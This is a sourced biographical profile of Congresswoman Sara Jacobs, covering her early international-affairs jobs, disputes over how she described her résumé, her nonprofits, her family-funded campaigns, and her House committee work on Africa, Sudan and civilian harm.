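# Sara Jacobs: from the United Nations and the State Department to the House Armed Services Committee

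## Who Sara Jacobs is, and her work in international affairs before politics

Sara Jacobs is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from San Diego, California. She took office in January 2021, a month before her 32nd birthday, and is now in her third two-year term. Her district, California's 51st, covers much of the city of San Diego along with El Cajon, La Mesa, Lemon Grove and two smaller communities. Her office's *Biography* lists her as a member of the House Armed Services Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She is the ranking member of the Foreign Affairs Committee's Subcommittee on Africa, meaning she is the senior Democrat on a subcommittee chaired by a Republican. She is also vice chair of the artificial intelligence working group of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of mostly centrist House Democrats.

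The House does most of its detailed work in committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees diplomacy, foreign aid and arms sales. The House Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Each NDAA is named for the fiscal year it covers. Separate appropriations laws provide the money. Because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, members add provisions to it that would probably fail as separate bills. The Senate writes its own version, and the negotiators who merge the two can drop an amendment that the House adopted.

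Jacobs had worked in conflict prevention before she joined these committees, and she has pointed to that experience as a qualification. In December 2020 she was the only incoming House Democrat to win a nomination to Foreign Affairs, and a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2020) cited her "years of service in foreign policy." A year earlier, as a candidate, she told Harrison (2019), in *Sara Jacobs on her family, issues, and spending*, that she was the most qualified person in the race because she knew the federal government from the inside. Both statements refer to four jobs she held between November 2012 and November 2016, from age 23 to 27.

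### Columbia University

Jacobs grew up in the San Diego area and went to Columbia University in New York, where she took a five-year joint program between the undergraduate college and the School of International and Public Affairs. She finished a B.A. in political science in 2011 and a Master of International Affairs in 2012. Both dates come from the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, which Voteview's *JACOBS, Sara (1989-)* reprints. For her master's, she specialized in international security policy and conflict resolution. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *California Gets a New Congresswoman* (2021), a reprint of Elizabeth Segran's profile for Columbia's alumni magazine, traces her interest to a class on American foreign policy that she took on a whim. Segran writes that as a graduate student, Jacobs studied the root causes of violence and the forces that tear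 countries apart.

Her master's program also included her first work for the United Nations, research for the Department of Peacekeeping Operations, which then ran the UN's peacekeeping missions from its New York headquarters. She told Harrison that she compared missions around the world to find out "what worked and what didn't." Her capstone report, the final project of the degree, argued that a mission should fit its internal structure to the needs of its leadership team and make sure its legal and military police teams know what they are supposed to do. This is her own summary, given seven years later. Capstones at the school are usually team projects for an outside client, so she may well have had co-authors.

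She had one other job as a student. *Organization* (2016), a directory of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign staff with short career histories, lists her as working on "Tri-state finance" for Barack Obama's re-election campaign from September 2011 to June 2012, which would mean fundraising around New York.

Jacobs's jobs at the UN, UNICEF and the State Department all began after she had finished her degrees. The dates therefore do not support the accusation in a later, hostile opinion column, The Coast News' *What does one of the richest men in the United States buy*, that she passed off student internships as professional experience. A better criticism of how she has described the State Department job concerns her rank and her employer.

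### The United Nations and UNICEF, 2012 to 2014

Jacobs told Harrison that after the master's degree she stayed on with the peacekeeping department as a consultant for six months. *Organization* dates the job from November 2012 to May 2013. The NewsLink Group's *Legislator Profile*, a biography published during her first term in Congress, gives her title as "Electoral Specialist." UN missions often help countries hold elections after a war, so the post makes sense in that department. Her duties are much less clear. Segran's profile says she drew up best practices for nations in conflict, but her biographies name no election she worked on and no guidance she wrote.

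The Biographical Directory lists her as "staff, United Nations" from 2012 to 2014, an entry that also covers UNICEF, the UN's agency for children. *Sara Jacobs*, from Iowa State University's Catt Center, dates the start of her UN work to 2011, which may reflect the student research or may be a mistake. The directory and the 2016 campaign list both give 2012, and they are more reliable. The word "staff" is loose, though, because the UN does not count its consultants as staff members.

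In May 2013 she moved to UNICEF's Innovation Unit in New York, where she stayed until January 2014. She described it to Harrison as a year-long assignment, but it lasted about eight months according to the campaign directory. Her title there was "Big Data Lead," according to The NewsLink Group.

A job advertisement from Jacobs's last month in the unit gives some idea of its big data work. Vertes (2014) posted it on the website of a Cambridge University research group. The unit wanted a data analyst for the Tower Project, a pilot that used the volume of phone calls and text messages to detect natural disasters and other kinds of social stress. The unit hoped that sudden changes in volume would alert UNICEF staff to a crisis early enough to respond better, but it was still testing whether the idea worked. The advertisement does not mention Jacobs, so saying that the Tower Project was hers would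 be a guess. But the unit offered its new analyst, on a six-month contract, "a lead role in a pilot innovation project," so "lead" in Jacobs's title could have meant running an experiment alone rather than managing a team. She later ran Project Connect, a school-mapping nonprofit that became a UNICEF program.

### The State Department, 2014 to 2015

Jacobs told Harrison that she took the UNICEF job while waiting for a security clearance to work at the State Department under Hillary Clinton, and that John Kerry had replaced Clinton as secretary by the time the clearance came through. Clinton had already left the department at the start of February 2013, three months before Jacobs went to UNICEF, so if Jacobs applied under Clinton, the clearance took at least a year.

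She started in February 2014 in the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, the office for preventing and responding to violent conflict. The bureau was then just over two years old. *Organization* lists her departure as August 2015, and the Biographical Directory gives the same years. By those dates, she stayed about eighteen months, longer than in any of her other three jobs.

Jacobs gave Harrison the fullest description of her duties. She was on the bureau's policy team and covered East and West Africa. She said she was also the bureau's lead on countering violent extremism, which means trying to keep people from joining groups such as al-Qaeda or Boko Haram. The Obama White House made this a priority and held a summit on it in February 2015. The NewsLink Group lists the same subjects, and Segran's profile adds Mali, where jihadist groups had taken over the north in 2012, and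 the Sahel, the dry belt of countries along the southern edge of the Sahara.

The only program Jacobs names in her account is the Security Governance Initiative, which Obama announced at a summit with African leaders in August 2014. The United States had long given its counterterrorism partners in Africa equipment and training. The initiative was supposed to shift some of that help toward improving how governments run their security forces, with more emphasis on human rights. Mali was among the first partner countries. Jacobs told Harrison that the initiative was part of her work but did not say what she contributed to it. In Congress, she has continued to argue for this approach to security aid.

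In that interview, she was fairly modest about her role. She said she attended many meetings with Obama, but as a "back bencher" supporting an assistant secretary or undersecretary, and that she often wrote memos that went to the White House. Because such memos have no public byline, it is hard to confirm her part in any particular decision. Most of what she says she worked on at the department rests on her word. The main exception is her supervisor's testimony, which came out during her first campaign.

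### The 2018 dispute over her résumé

Jacobs entered politics in November 2017, when she announced a run for the House in a district north of San Diego. Times of San Diego (2017) called her an "Obama-era State Department official." Her campaign website went further, describing her as a "policy maker" who had worked in "key policy positions at the State Department."

On March 27, 2018, the San Diego Union-Tribune published an article by Joshua Stewart under a headline saying that Jacobs had inflated her résumé. The details here come from *California Dem Candidate Inflated Resume*, a summary of Stewart's reporting in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site unsympathetic to her. Jacobs had worked at the State Department as a contractor, employed by an outside company rather than by the government. Cindy Huang, her former supervisor, said that Jacobs's position was slightly above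 entry level and that she did not create policy. Jacobs wrote analysis and reports that people several steps above her used to make policy. As Huang understood the rules, contractors could do research and offer recommendations but "cannot be decision makers in the policy process."

Huang is a strong witness. She had supervised the work and had praised Jacobs's ability as an analyst in one of Jacobs's own campaign advertisements, so she was not an opponent. Federal contracting rules also support her account. They reserve decisions about an agency's policy for government employees but allow contractors to prepare studies and options for those employees to use.

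Chelsea Brossard, the campaign's spokeswoman, answered that the description was accurate and transparent. She said it was fair to call Jacobs an experienced policymaker because Jacobs had been "heavily involved in the policy making process, which includes advising." Jacobs's advice did have to go up the chain of command for a decision, Brossard said, "as would be true anywhere in government."

The reply, as the Washington Free Beacon reports it, did not dispute that Jacobs was a contractor or that Huang had described the work correctly. It stretched the word "policymaker" to cover people who advise policymakers. This usage has some basis, since a junior civil servant at the State Department also sends drafts upward and rarely decides anything, and people in Washington loosely describe everyone in that chain as working "on policy." But nearly every analyst there would qualify under that definition,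 and a voter reading "key policy positions" would have pictured someone much more senior.

The December 2020 press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs gives her a different title, "Conflict and Stabilization Policy Officer." Her current official biography gives no job title and says only that she worked in the bureau. The directory *Organization* already used the "policy officer" title in 2016, when Jacobs was on Clinton's staff and not running for office, so she did not invent it for her campaign. The directory gives no source for her entry, but the entry lists the month she started and finished each job, so it most likely comes from her own résumé. The title is also consistent with everything Huang said, because it describes a function that a contractor can fill. Still, readers who see "officer in the U.S. Department of State" will tend to assume she was a government employee.

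Descriptions of the job have varied a good deal over the years, as the table shows. The table includes *Sara Jacobs*, a biography from her first term on the website of the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference.

| When | Where | Description of the State Department job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Organization* | "Conflict and stabilization policy officer" |
| November 2017 | Times of San Diego | "Obama-era State Department official" |
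| Early 2018 | Campaign website, quoted by Washington Free Beacon | "policy maker" in "key policy positions" |
| December 2020 | Press release, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs | "Conflict and Stabilization Policy Officer" |
| June 2021 | Magazine profile, reprinted by Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs | "developed policies" on Mali and the Sahel |
| First term | ASU+GSV Summit | "policy positions" |
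| 2021–22 | The NewsLink Group | "served in" the bureau |
| Third term | Biography, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs | "worked in" the bureau |

"Policy maker" does not reappear after 2018, and the current wording on her official website is plain and accurate. None of these descriptions mentions that she was a contractor. She was still making the broader claim in December 2019, when she was running for Congress a second time and told Harrison that she had experience "creating and implementing public policy in the federal government."

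The issue came back in that second race. In February 2020 Jess Durfee, a Democratic National Committee member and treasurer for Jacobs's rival Georgette Gómez, brought up the Union-Tribune article at a news conference about Jacobs's campaign mailers. Hong (2020), in *Local Democrats Call Out Congressional Candidate For Misleading Mailers*, reported for the local public broadcaster KPBS that the article had found Jacobs claimed to be a policymaker when she was a contractor with "no direct role in policymaking." That wording is better than the Washington Free Beacon's "banned from making policy," because the rules barred her from making decisions but not from influencing them. Huang's account suggests that her reports reached people who could make those decisions.

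Segran's profile contains a different exaggeration, which Jacobs's congressional staff left in when they reprinted it. Segran writes that Jacobs spent her twenties traveling the globe to "broker peace in the real world." The jobs Jacobs held up to the end of 2016 were at headquarters in New York and Washington, and no description of them includes mediation. She may have made official trips, but the long travels she described to Harrison, through Africa, Central Asia and Latin America, were in 2017 for Project Connect, to get schools online.

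### The Clinton campaign, 2015 to 2016

Jacobs went from the State Department to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, headquartered in Brooklyn. She told Harrison that she joined in the summer of 2015, but *Organization* lists November 2015 next to her name, and Iowa State University's Catt Center gives 2016, which is too late. It is hard to choose between the first two dates because the directory has her leaving the State Department in August, which would allow a start at the very end of the summer, and its compiler warns that the page has many gaps.

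The current biography from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls her "a foreign policy advisor to Secretary Hillary Clinton during the 2016 presidential campaign." ("Secretary" is a courtesy title here; Clinton had been out of office for more than two years when Jacobs joined.) Jacobs's work on the campaign's policy staff is well established, but her seniority there is less clear. *Organization* lists her as "Policy Advisor," one of several people with that title, and lists Laura Rosenberger, a former National Security Council official who ran the foreign policy side day to day, as "Foreign Policy Advisor."

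Shortly before the Iowa caucuses in February 2016, a writer for Jewish Journal asked Rosenberger how many paid staff she had on her team. She laughed, because she was the only one. That July, Booker (2016), in *Clinton Campaign's Foreign and National Security Advisers*, a briefing for the Washington publication National Journal, named three principal staff who coordinated foreign and national security policy: Jake Sullivan, Clinton's senior policy adviser; Rosenberger; and Rosenberger's new deputy, Bishop Garrison. Jacobs is not among them, nor is she among the outside experts in Booker's list of advisers and working groups, which includes former cabinet members and ambassadors.

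Even so, Jacobs was most likely a junior policy aide who spent much of her time on foreign affairs. Booker was listing only the top of a campaign that had almost 700 paid employees by June 2016, so most of the staff would be missing. Rosenberger may have counted only the people who reported to her, while Jacobs helped from the general policy staff. The 2020 press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs fits this reading better than the current biography does, since it places her "on the foreign policy team" without suggesting that she personally advised the candidate.

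Jacobs's description of her work fits a junior role. She told Harrison that she helped staff Clinton's meetings with foreign heads of state when they came to New York for the UN General Assembly. No position paper or speech from the campaign has her name on it, which is normal for a policy aide. Much of what she recalled was ordinary campaigning. Headquarters sent its staff to New Hampshire for ten days before the February 2016 primary, and she later worked in Tampa and Pittsburgh. Clinton lost Florida, Pennsylvania and the presidential election that November.

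## Two nonprofits and two campaigns for Congress, 2017 to 2020

In January 2017, two months after Clinton's defeat, Jacobs started a nonprofit called Project Connect. By November she was also running for Congress. She lost that race, helped set up a coalition against child poverty in San Diego, and won a House seat in a different district in November 2020. She paid for most of the campaigning, and some of the charity work, with her own money.

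### Project Connect

Project Connect set out to map every school in the world and show, in real time, how good each school's internet connection was. According to London TechWatch, a technology news site, Jacobs partnered from the start with the Ventures Team in UNICEF's Office of Innovation. She had worked in UNICEF's Innovation Unit in 2013.

In *Project Connect Launches Interactive Map*, Jacobs traced her interest to a trip through Mauritania, where she saw computers sitting unused because nobody could keep them charged and good teaching materials sitting unused because they needed the internet. Many governments had promised to connect their schools, she wrote, but few could track their own progress. In *Launches First of Its Kind, Interactive Map Visualizing the Digital Divide*, Jacobs (2018) added that in parts of the developing world it was hard even to find out where the schools were.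 She worried that aid would go to schools already online and leave the others further behind. A map could also help in emergencies, when schools often serve as relief centers.

According to UNICEF's *School Mapping*, the agency was trying several ways to find schools. It collected existing lists from governments and aid groups and used crowdsourcing, in which many people each contribute a little information. With the company Development Seed and a group at UC San Diego, it was also developing convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning used for image recognition, to find schools in high-resolution satellite images. By then UNICEF had more than 100,000 data points from countries including Brazil, Colombia and Mauritania. In Kyrgyzstan, 30% of schools had internet access in March 2017, and the government expected to reach 60% within the next school year. The map was meant to help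 check promises like that.

UNICEF describes all this as its own work, so it is unclear how much of the machine learning Jacobs's team did. Jacobs was the nonprofit's founding chief executive. In November 2018 she announced its public map, which she called an alpha version, or early release for testing. The map ran on Magic Box, a data platform that UNICEF had built.

The map grew much larger after UNICEF made it part of a bigger program, Giga. UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, launched Giga in 2019 to connect every school to the internet by 2030. Project Connect's *Overview*, a guide to the software, calls the map "the data foundation for Giga." O'Riordan (2021), in *Giga*, reported more than 920,000 mapped schools in 40 countries. The map is now called Giga Maps and covers more than 2.2 million schools in 140 countries, according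 to Giga's *It began with a question*. Most of that growth came after Jacobs left. By February 2020 the local press was calling her the nonprofit's former chief executive.

Project Connect became the mapping part of Giga, which UNICEF runs jointly with the ITU, and Giga now describes it as an "early tool." The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs overstates its standing by saying that it "has since become one of UNICEF's flagship programs." "Flagship" would be a fair word for Giga itself. UNICEF's *Help Giga to connect every school to the Internet* points out that Giga is the only connectivity initiative that the UN secretary-general's plan for digital cooperation mentions by name.

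Giga's account of its own history also has a gap, because it leaves out Jacobs. It traces the program to 2018, when a UNICEF official, Sharad Sapra, asked his colleague Christopher Fabian how many schools there were in the world. Project Connect had been working on that question with UNICEF since early 2017, so Jacobs deserves more credit than Giga gives her.

### San Diego for Every Child

Jacobs proposed San Diego for Every Child, a coalition against child poverty, in 2018, and it started in January 2020. Her official biography says she founded it in 2018, but the coalition's *2024 Impact Report* (2024), which opens with a letter from Jacobs, says it began in January 2020. *Local Coalition Tackles Child Poverty* (Warth, 2020) reported the official launch that month. The coalition's director, Erin Hogeboom, told Warth that Jacobs had taken the idea to Jewish Family Service of San Diego,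 a local charity, in the fall of 2018.

The launch came seven weeks before a congressional primary in which Jacobs was running, and it surely helped her campaign. But she had proposed the coalition about a year before that House seat opened, so she is unlikely to have invented it for the race. San Diego for Every Child (2020) announced at the launch that she had spent the previous year developing the coalition and would pay for its infrastructure for two years.

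The coalition is not a separate charity; Jewish Family Service, its fiscal sponsor, receives and manages donations to the coalition. The coalition aims to halve child poverty in San Diego County by 2030. Because the county is expensive, the coalition counts children as poor if their family's income is below twice the federal poverty level. By that measure, about 40% of children under 12, or more than 190,000, were poor in 2017.

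Most of the coalition's work is coordination and lobbying. In the first three months of the pandemic, it held more than 50 meetings to help local charities work together. It also gave more than $675,000 in cash to families and child care providers that year.

Its best-known project is a guaranteed income pilot that began in March 2022, when Jacobs was already in Congress. It gave 150 low-income families $500 a month for two years to spend however they liked. KPBS (2024) reported that about 3,500 people from four neighborhoods had applied and that the charity picked the families at random. Jewish Family Service ran the $2.9 million pilot with state funding, according to KPBS's *Guaranteed income program will provide $500 monthly to San Diego families* (2022).

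Families who agreed to share their spending data used 37% of the money for food and groceries and 30% for retail goods and services, according to Jewish Family Service of San Diego's *2024 Programs Report* (2024). The charity also says families reported a 75% increase in life satisfaction and a 51% improvement in their outlook on the future. These gains are weak evidence that the payments worked, because they are self-reported and many families' lives may have improved anyway as the pandemic eased. The pilot was also a randomized trial, which can separate the effect of the payments from that of the easing pandemic by comparing recipients with similar families who got no payments. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Guaranteed Income Research was still working on that study when the charity published its report.

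There is even less evidence about child poverty in the county as a whole. The coalition's 2024 report lists its meetings, grants and campaigns but gives no newer poverty count to compare with the one from 2017. The coalition argues that an expanded federal child tax credit, which Congress let lapse, would have met its goal "single-handedly," but for that claim it uses the ordinary federal poverty level, which is half its usual threshold. The coalition was also small. It spent $197,500 in 2024, mostly on staff, and was unlikely to have a measurable effect on poverty across the county.

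### The 2018 race in the 49th district

California's 49th district ran up the coast from the UC San Diego campus into southern Orange County. Its congressman, the Republican Darrell Issa, had barely won re-election in 2016 against Doug Applegate, a retired Marine colonel. Jacobs was the fourth Democrat to challenge Issa, as Chris Jennewein reported in Times of San Diego. The others were Applegate, the environmental lawyer Mike Levin, and the business owner Paul Kerr. Issa later dropped out, leaving the seat open.

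In California's primary, candidates of all parties run on one ballot and the top two advance to the general election. Jacobs came third in June 2018 with 15.8% of the vote, according to The American Prospect. The Republican Diane Harkey had 25.5% and Levin had 17.5%, so Jacobs missed the general election by less than two points. Levin beat Harkey that November.

Her family's money was already an issue. Her grandfather Irwin Jacobs co-founded Qualcomm, which makes mobile phone chips, and Forbes put his fortune at more than $1 billion. In an opinion column for The Coast News, David Dozier, a retired journalism professor and a Democrat, argued that her grandfather was buying her a seat in Congress. "Her only visible qualification for the job is her grandfather's checkbook," he wrote. Dozier also noted that she had moved to the district in late 2017 to run there.

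Dozier also repeated a Union-Tribune report that Hillary Clinton's campaign first turned Jacobs down, then hired her after a major Democratic fundraiser lobbied its chairman, John Podesta, on her behalf. Dozier is a hostile, secondhand source, and the order of events does not prove that the lobbying got Jacobs the job. But if the report is right, her family's standing as donors probably helped her get a job she later campaigned on.

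### The 2020 race in the 53rd district

In September 2019 Susan Davis, the Democrat who represented the 53rd district, announced her retirement. Jacobs soon entered the race to succeed her, which drew fourteen candidates. The district covered parts of San Diego, Chula Vista and El Cajon. It was much safer for Democrats than the 49th had been, since Davis had won 64% of the primary vote in 2018.

Jacobs's main rival was Georgette Gómez, the president of the San Diego City Council. According to Sludge's *Qualcomm Billionaires Launch Last Minute Attack on Granddaughter’s Progressive Opponent* (2020), both supported the Green New Deal, Medicare for All (government health insurance for everyone) and a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Their backers differed more than their platforms. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez endorsed Gómez, as did Justice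 Democrats, a group that supports left-wing challengers. Several leaders of the centrist New Democrat Coalition supported Jacobs, who, unlike Gómez, had never held local office.

The local Democratic Party endorsed Gómez, which led to a dispute in February 2020. Some of Jacobs's mailers carried the party's donkey logo and the words "endorsed by California Democrats." Hong reported that neither the state party nor the county party had endorsed her. Will Rodriguez-Kennedy, the county party's chair, accused her of "trying to fool voters." Her campaign replied that prominent California Democrats had endorsed her, including Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis and several members of Congress.

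The mailer was misleading. The phrase was true if it meant individual Democrats, but most voters who saw it next to the logo would have thought it meant the party. Her 2018 campaign had defended the term "policy maker" in much the same way.

Jacobs finished first in March despite the dispute, with 29.6% of the early count, according to Fox Business' *Qualcomm founder pouring millions into California congressional race to elect granddaughter*. Gómez came second, so the November election was between two Democrats. Jacobs won it by 199,244 votes to 135,614, or 59.5% to 40.5%, according to the certified totals that Akashic's *CA-53* takes from the MIT Election Data and Science Lab. Some accounts give lower totals, probably from before the count was complete, but the percentages are the same.

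### How much the family spent, and whether it bought the seat

Federal law capped what a person could give to someone else's campaign at $5,600 for the 2020 cycle. The San Diego Reader found that Irwin Jacobs, his wife Joan and their four sons had each given that much by the end of September 2019. The law does not limit what candidates can spend on their own campaigns or what people can give to super PACs, which are political committees that can spend as much as they like as long as they do not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Most of the family's money went through these two channels.

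| | 2018, 49th district | 2020, 53rd district |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs's own money | $2,155,798 | $6,921,255 |
| Share of her campaign's funds | 74% | About 90% |
| Grandparents' gifts to super PACs that backed her | $2.5 million | $3 million |
| Result | Third in the primary | Won the general election |

The figures for Jacobs's self-funding come from Legilist, which compiles campaign filings. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, also puts the self-funded share of her 2020 campaign at about 90%. She had put in about $2.75 million by the end of March 2020, according to the FEC (2020), the federal agency that enforces campaign finance law, so the other $4.2 million or so came during the contest with Gómez.

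In 2018 the grandparents' money went to Women Vote!, a national super PAC that ran television ads for Jacobs, according to the San Diego Reader's *Irwin Jacobs' $9.9 million drives granddaughter’s House hopes*. The $9.9 million in the headline is what the couple had given to all federal campaigns since 1982. In 2020 they were the only donors to Forward California, a super PAC formed that January to support her. It spent about $2.7 million, according to ProPublica's *California’s 53rd District House Race*, and that was more than 70% of all outside spending in the race.

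About $704,000 of that paid for a late television campaign against Gómez. The ad claimed she "changed her position" on an affordable housing rule after taking money from developers and lobbyists. Gómez's lawyers told stations to stop running it and denied her position had changed. Sludge's account supports her. The mayor had vetoed her original plan, she lacked the votes to override him, and she rewrote it with compromises he would accept.

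Outside groups also helped Gómez. DMFI PAC, a pro-Israel Democratic group, spent about $330,000 on ads against Jacobs, and two other groups each spent roughly $150,000 supporting Gómez. But Gómez's campaign raised only $1.7 million, about a quarter of what Jacobs gave her own campaign. Gómez's only disclosed asset was a bank account holding at most $15,000, while Jacobs reported owning up to $25 million in Qualcomm stock.

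Gómez's strategist, Dan Rottenstreich, told Sludge that it was "laughable" to call a super PAC with millions from the Jacobs family independent of Sara Jacobs, and accused her of bending the rules against coordination. The law allows relatives to fund a super PAC. Family ties are a fair reason for suspicion but not evidence that her campaign and the super PAC planned anything together.

Jacobs's campaign did not immediately respond when Sludge asked about the spending. On her website, she supported public matching funds for small donations and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened the way for super PACs. She answered the charge that she had nothing to offer but money by pointing to her federal experience.

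Jacobs and her grandfather put more than $4.6 million into the 2018 race, but she came third, so money alone was not enough. In 2020, money probably mattered most in the primary. An early poll had Jacobs, who had never held office, at 23% and Gómez, the president of the city council, at 5%. Forward California had only just started its ads, so her lead more likely came from her own spending and from voters who remembered her from 2018.

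Jacobs's 19-point win in the general election is harder to attribute to money alone. No Republican was on the ballot, so conservative and centrist voters had to choose between two Democrats or skip the race, and many of them would have preferred Jacobs to a candidate whom Sanders had endorsed. Without her fortune, though, she might well not have reached the general election.

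## Her work on the Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees

Less than three weeks after Jacobs won her seat, Speaker Nancy Pelosi put her on the House Democratic Steering and Policy Committee, which recommends Democrats' committee assignments. Jacobs represented the incoming freshmen, who had nominated her unanimously, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Congresswoman-Elect Sara Jacobs Receives First Legislative Committee Assignment* (2020). She soon had seats on the two committees closest to her earlier work. Pelosi announced her nomination to Foreign Affairs on December 18, 2020. Pelosi announced the Armed Services nomination on January 5, 2021, in the Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi Announces Additional Committee Assignments for 117th Congress* (2021).

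Jacobs succeeded Susan Davis in the 53rd district and on the Armed Services Committee, where she became San Diego's only member. Nearly a fifth of the region's economy is tied to military and defense spending, according to Jennewein (2021), in *New Rep. Sara Jacobs Appointed to Influential House Armed Services Committee*. Jacobs told him her goals on the committee included child care for every military family and "an end to the forever wars."

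In her first term, Jacobs sat on the Foreign Affairs subcommittee for international development and international organizations. She chaired its May 2022 hearing on the Global Fragility Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Congresswoman Jacobs Presides Over House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee Hearing* (2022). The 2019 law requires long-term plans for preventing conflict in unstable countries. After Republicans won the House, she became ranking member of the Africa subcommittee in February 2023, at the start of her second term. She still holds that post and also sits on the Western Hemisphere subcommittee in the current Congress. A ranking member questions witnesses and speaks for her party but does not decide which hearings to hold or which bills get a vote, so most of Jacobs' proposals on Africa have not been adopted.

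### Her case against a security-first policy in Africa

In December 2022, while African leaders were in Washington for a summit, Jacobs published an essay in the magazine *Foreign Policy* called "Good Governance, Not Guns." She discussed the same issues a few months later in a Responsible Statecraft interview, *Progressive Dem explains how to navigate a multipolar world* (2023). She said the United States had long treated African governments mainly as partners in counterterrorism, with military aid as its main tool. Extremism kept growing despite 20 years of American equipment and training worth billions of dollars. She thinks preventing it depends on stopping governments from attacking their own people.

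She traces this view to her State Department job. In *Shifting US perspectives on Africa*, a podcast for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, she recalled that her team had gone through the research on violent extremism and found that one of the main drivers was state violence against a person or someone they loved (Jacobs and Signé, 2026). By arming abusive forces, she said, the United States might be creating the problem it was trying to solve. This is the clearest link she has drawn between an earlier job and her work in Congress. It also fits her former supervisor's description of that job as analyzing evidence for more senior people.

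The growth of extremism during those 20 years is weak evidence by itself, because the United States tends to send counterterrorism aid where the threat is already rising. Research on why people join extremist groups is a better basis for her argument, but it shows only that abuse by security forces helps those groups recruit. It doesn't establish whether American aid makes the abuse worse, which probably varies by country.

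Jacobs wants to change how the United States gives military aid, not end it. She told Signé that existing laws against helping abusive forces are "kind of blunt instruments," and she has proposed a graded system instead. The United States would score each country on how well it governs its security forces and put it in one of four tiers. Countries in the lowest tier would get only basic support, and those in the highest could get any kind of security aid. A country in either middle tier could sign a compact under which the United States would pay for reforms to move it up a tier. In 2023 she had told Responsible Statecraft that she was interested in copying the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency that gives development money to countries that meet governance standards.

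The difficulty is who would do the scoring, because an administration that wanted a military base or a mining deal would have reason to score a government generously. Jacobs has noticed a similar problem in the Trump administration's health agreements with African countries. She likes the idea of multi-year agreements that spell out what each side will do, but she worries that officials are using them to extract mineral deals and to get countries to accept people the United States wants to send to a third country.

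Another objection is that governments will turn to Russia or China if Washington attaches too many conditions. Jacobs answered it in 2023 by citing a report from the Stimson Center, another think tank. She said that governments change arms suppliers for complicated reasons and would not necessarily switch over one refused sale. She may be right about most countries, but Mali is a harder case, since its military rulers brought in Russian mercenaries in late 2021 while France, its main outside security partner, was cutting back its forces. Jacobs also thinks that matching Russia and China "one for one" is a poor goal, because it leads the United States to back authoritarian governments it would otherwise avoid. She wants the United States to engage with Africa "for its own sake."

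She attributes her general caution about military force more to her age than to her jobs. In 2023 she said that older policymakers learned from Rwanda and the Balkans that American action could have prevented suffering, while her generation grew up with Iraq and Afghanistan and saw American action cause it. She also did not mention her time in the UN's peacekeeping department when she defended peacekeeping to Signé. She called peacekeeping a cheaper way to share the burden of intervention, and named Sierra Leone as a success and Haiti and Mali as failures. In the 1990s Congress capped what the United States could pay toward peacekeeping, which left the country in arrears. She has introduced a bill to pay the country's UN dues in full.

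### Sudan and arms sales to the United Arab Emirates

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war since April 2023. Jacobs accuses the United Arab Emirates (UAE) of arming the RSF, which the UAE denies. The UAE is a close American partner and buys American weapons.

At a subcommittee hearing in December 2023, she called for pressure on the UAE over the weapons, according to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Urges Thoughtful Implementation of the Global Fragility Act* (2023). The next month she joined the Republican chairmen of the full committee and the Africa subcommittee in a resolution on the war. It called on the UAE and Egypt, among others, to support diplomatic efforts to end the fighting, according to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Helps Introduce Bipartisan Resolution Condemning Continued Violence in Sudan* (2024). This request was much milder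 than what she had asked for at the hearing, which probably made the resolution easier for Republicans to sign.

In March 2024 she met Sudanese refugees who had fled to the border, and came back arguing that the United States had a moral duty to stop selling arms to the UAE. The Stand Up for Sudan Act would block American arms exports to the UAE until the administration certified that the UAE was not giving the RSF material support. Jacobs also backs the Block the Bombs bill, which would restrict weapons for Israel, and told Signé that both bills would hold allies "to the same standards we hold everyone else."

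She named the two bills in September 2026 when Signé asked which accomplishments made her proudest, but neither had become law. The UAE can buy weapons from other countries, so even a complete ban on American arms sales might not stop it from supplying the RSF. A ban would at least raise the cost of doing so, and the United States would no longer be rewarding a government that Jacobs believes is helping to prolong the war.

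Conditions in Sudan have meanwhile worsened. At a December 2025 hearing, Jacobs criticized the Trump administration for cutting foreign aid and failing to hold the UAE accountable (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Slams Trump Administration’s Failures to Bring Peace and Stability*, 2025). In June 2026, she and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, asked the State Department to secure an agreement to halt the RSF's siege of the city of El Obeid. According to their statement, the RSF had been destroying hospitals and schools there for six months, after a similar assault on El Fasher the year before (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Meeks Issue Statement on RSF Siege of El Obeid*, 2026).

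### Protecting civilians in war

During her first term, Jacobs helped found the Protection of Civilians in Conflict Caucus, an informal group of members with no power over legislation. *Rep. Sara Jacobs (CA-51)*, a profile by the liberal pro-Israel group J Street, lists her as a founding co-chair. She credits the caucus with helping to set up a Pentagon center on civilian harm, put language on civilian harm into law and change the military's manual on the law of war. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin also had a role in creating the center, which he ordered in August 2022 as part of his own plan to reduce civilian deaths.

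Jacobs worked on a more specific case in the fiscal 2027 NDAA. In February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), an article by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. Jacobs's office put the reported toll at more than 175 students and teachers. More than 160 members of Congress have demanded an explanation. Early reporting suggested that overreliance on AI may have been partly to blame, but the official investigation was still going on in November 2026.

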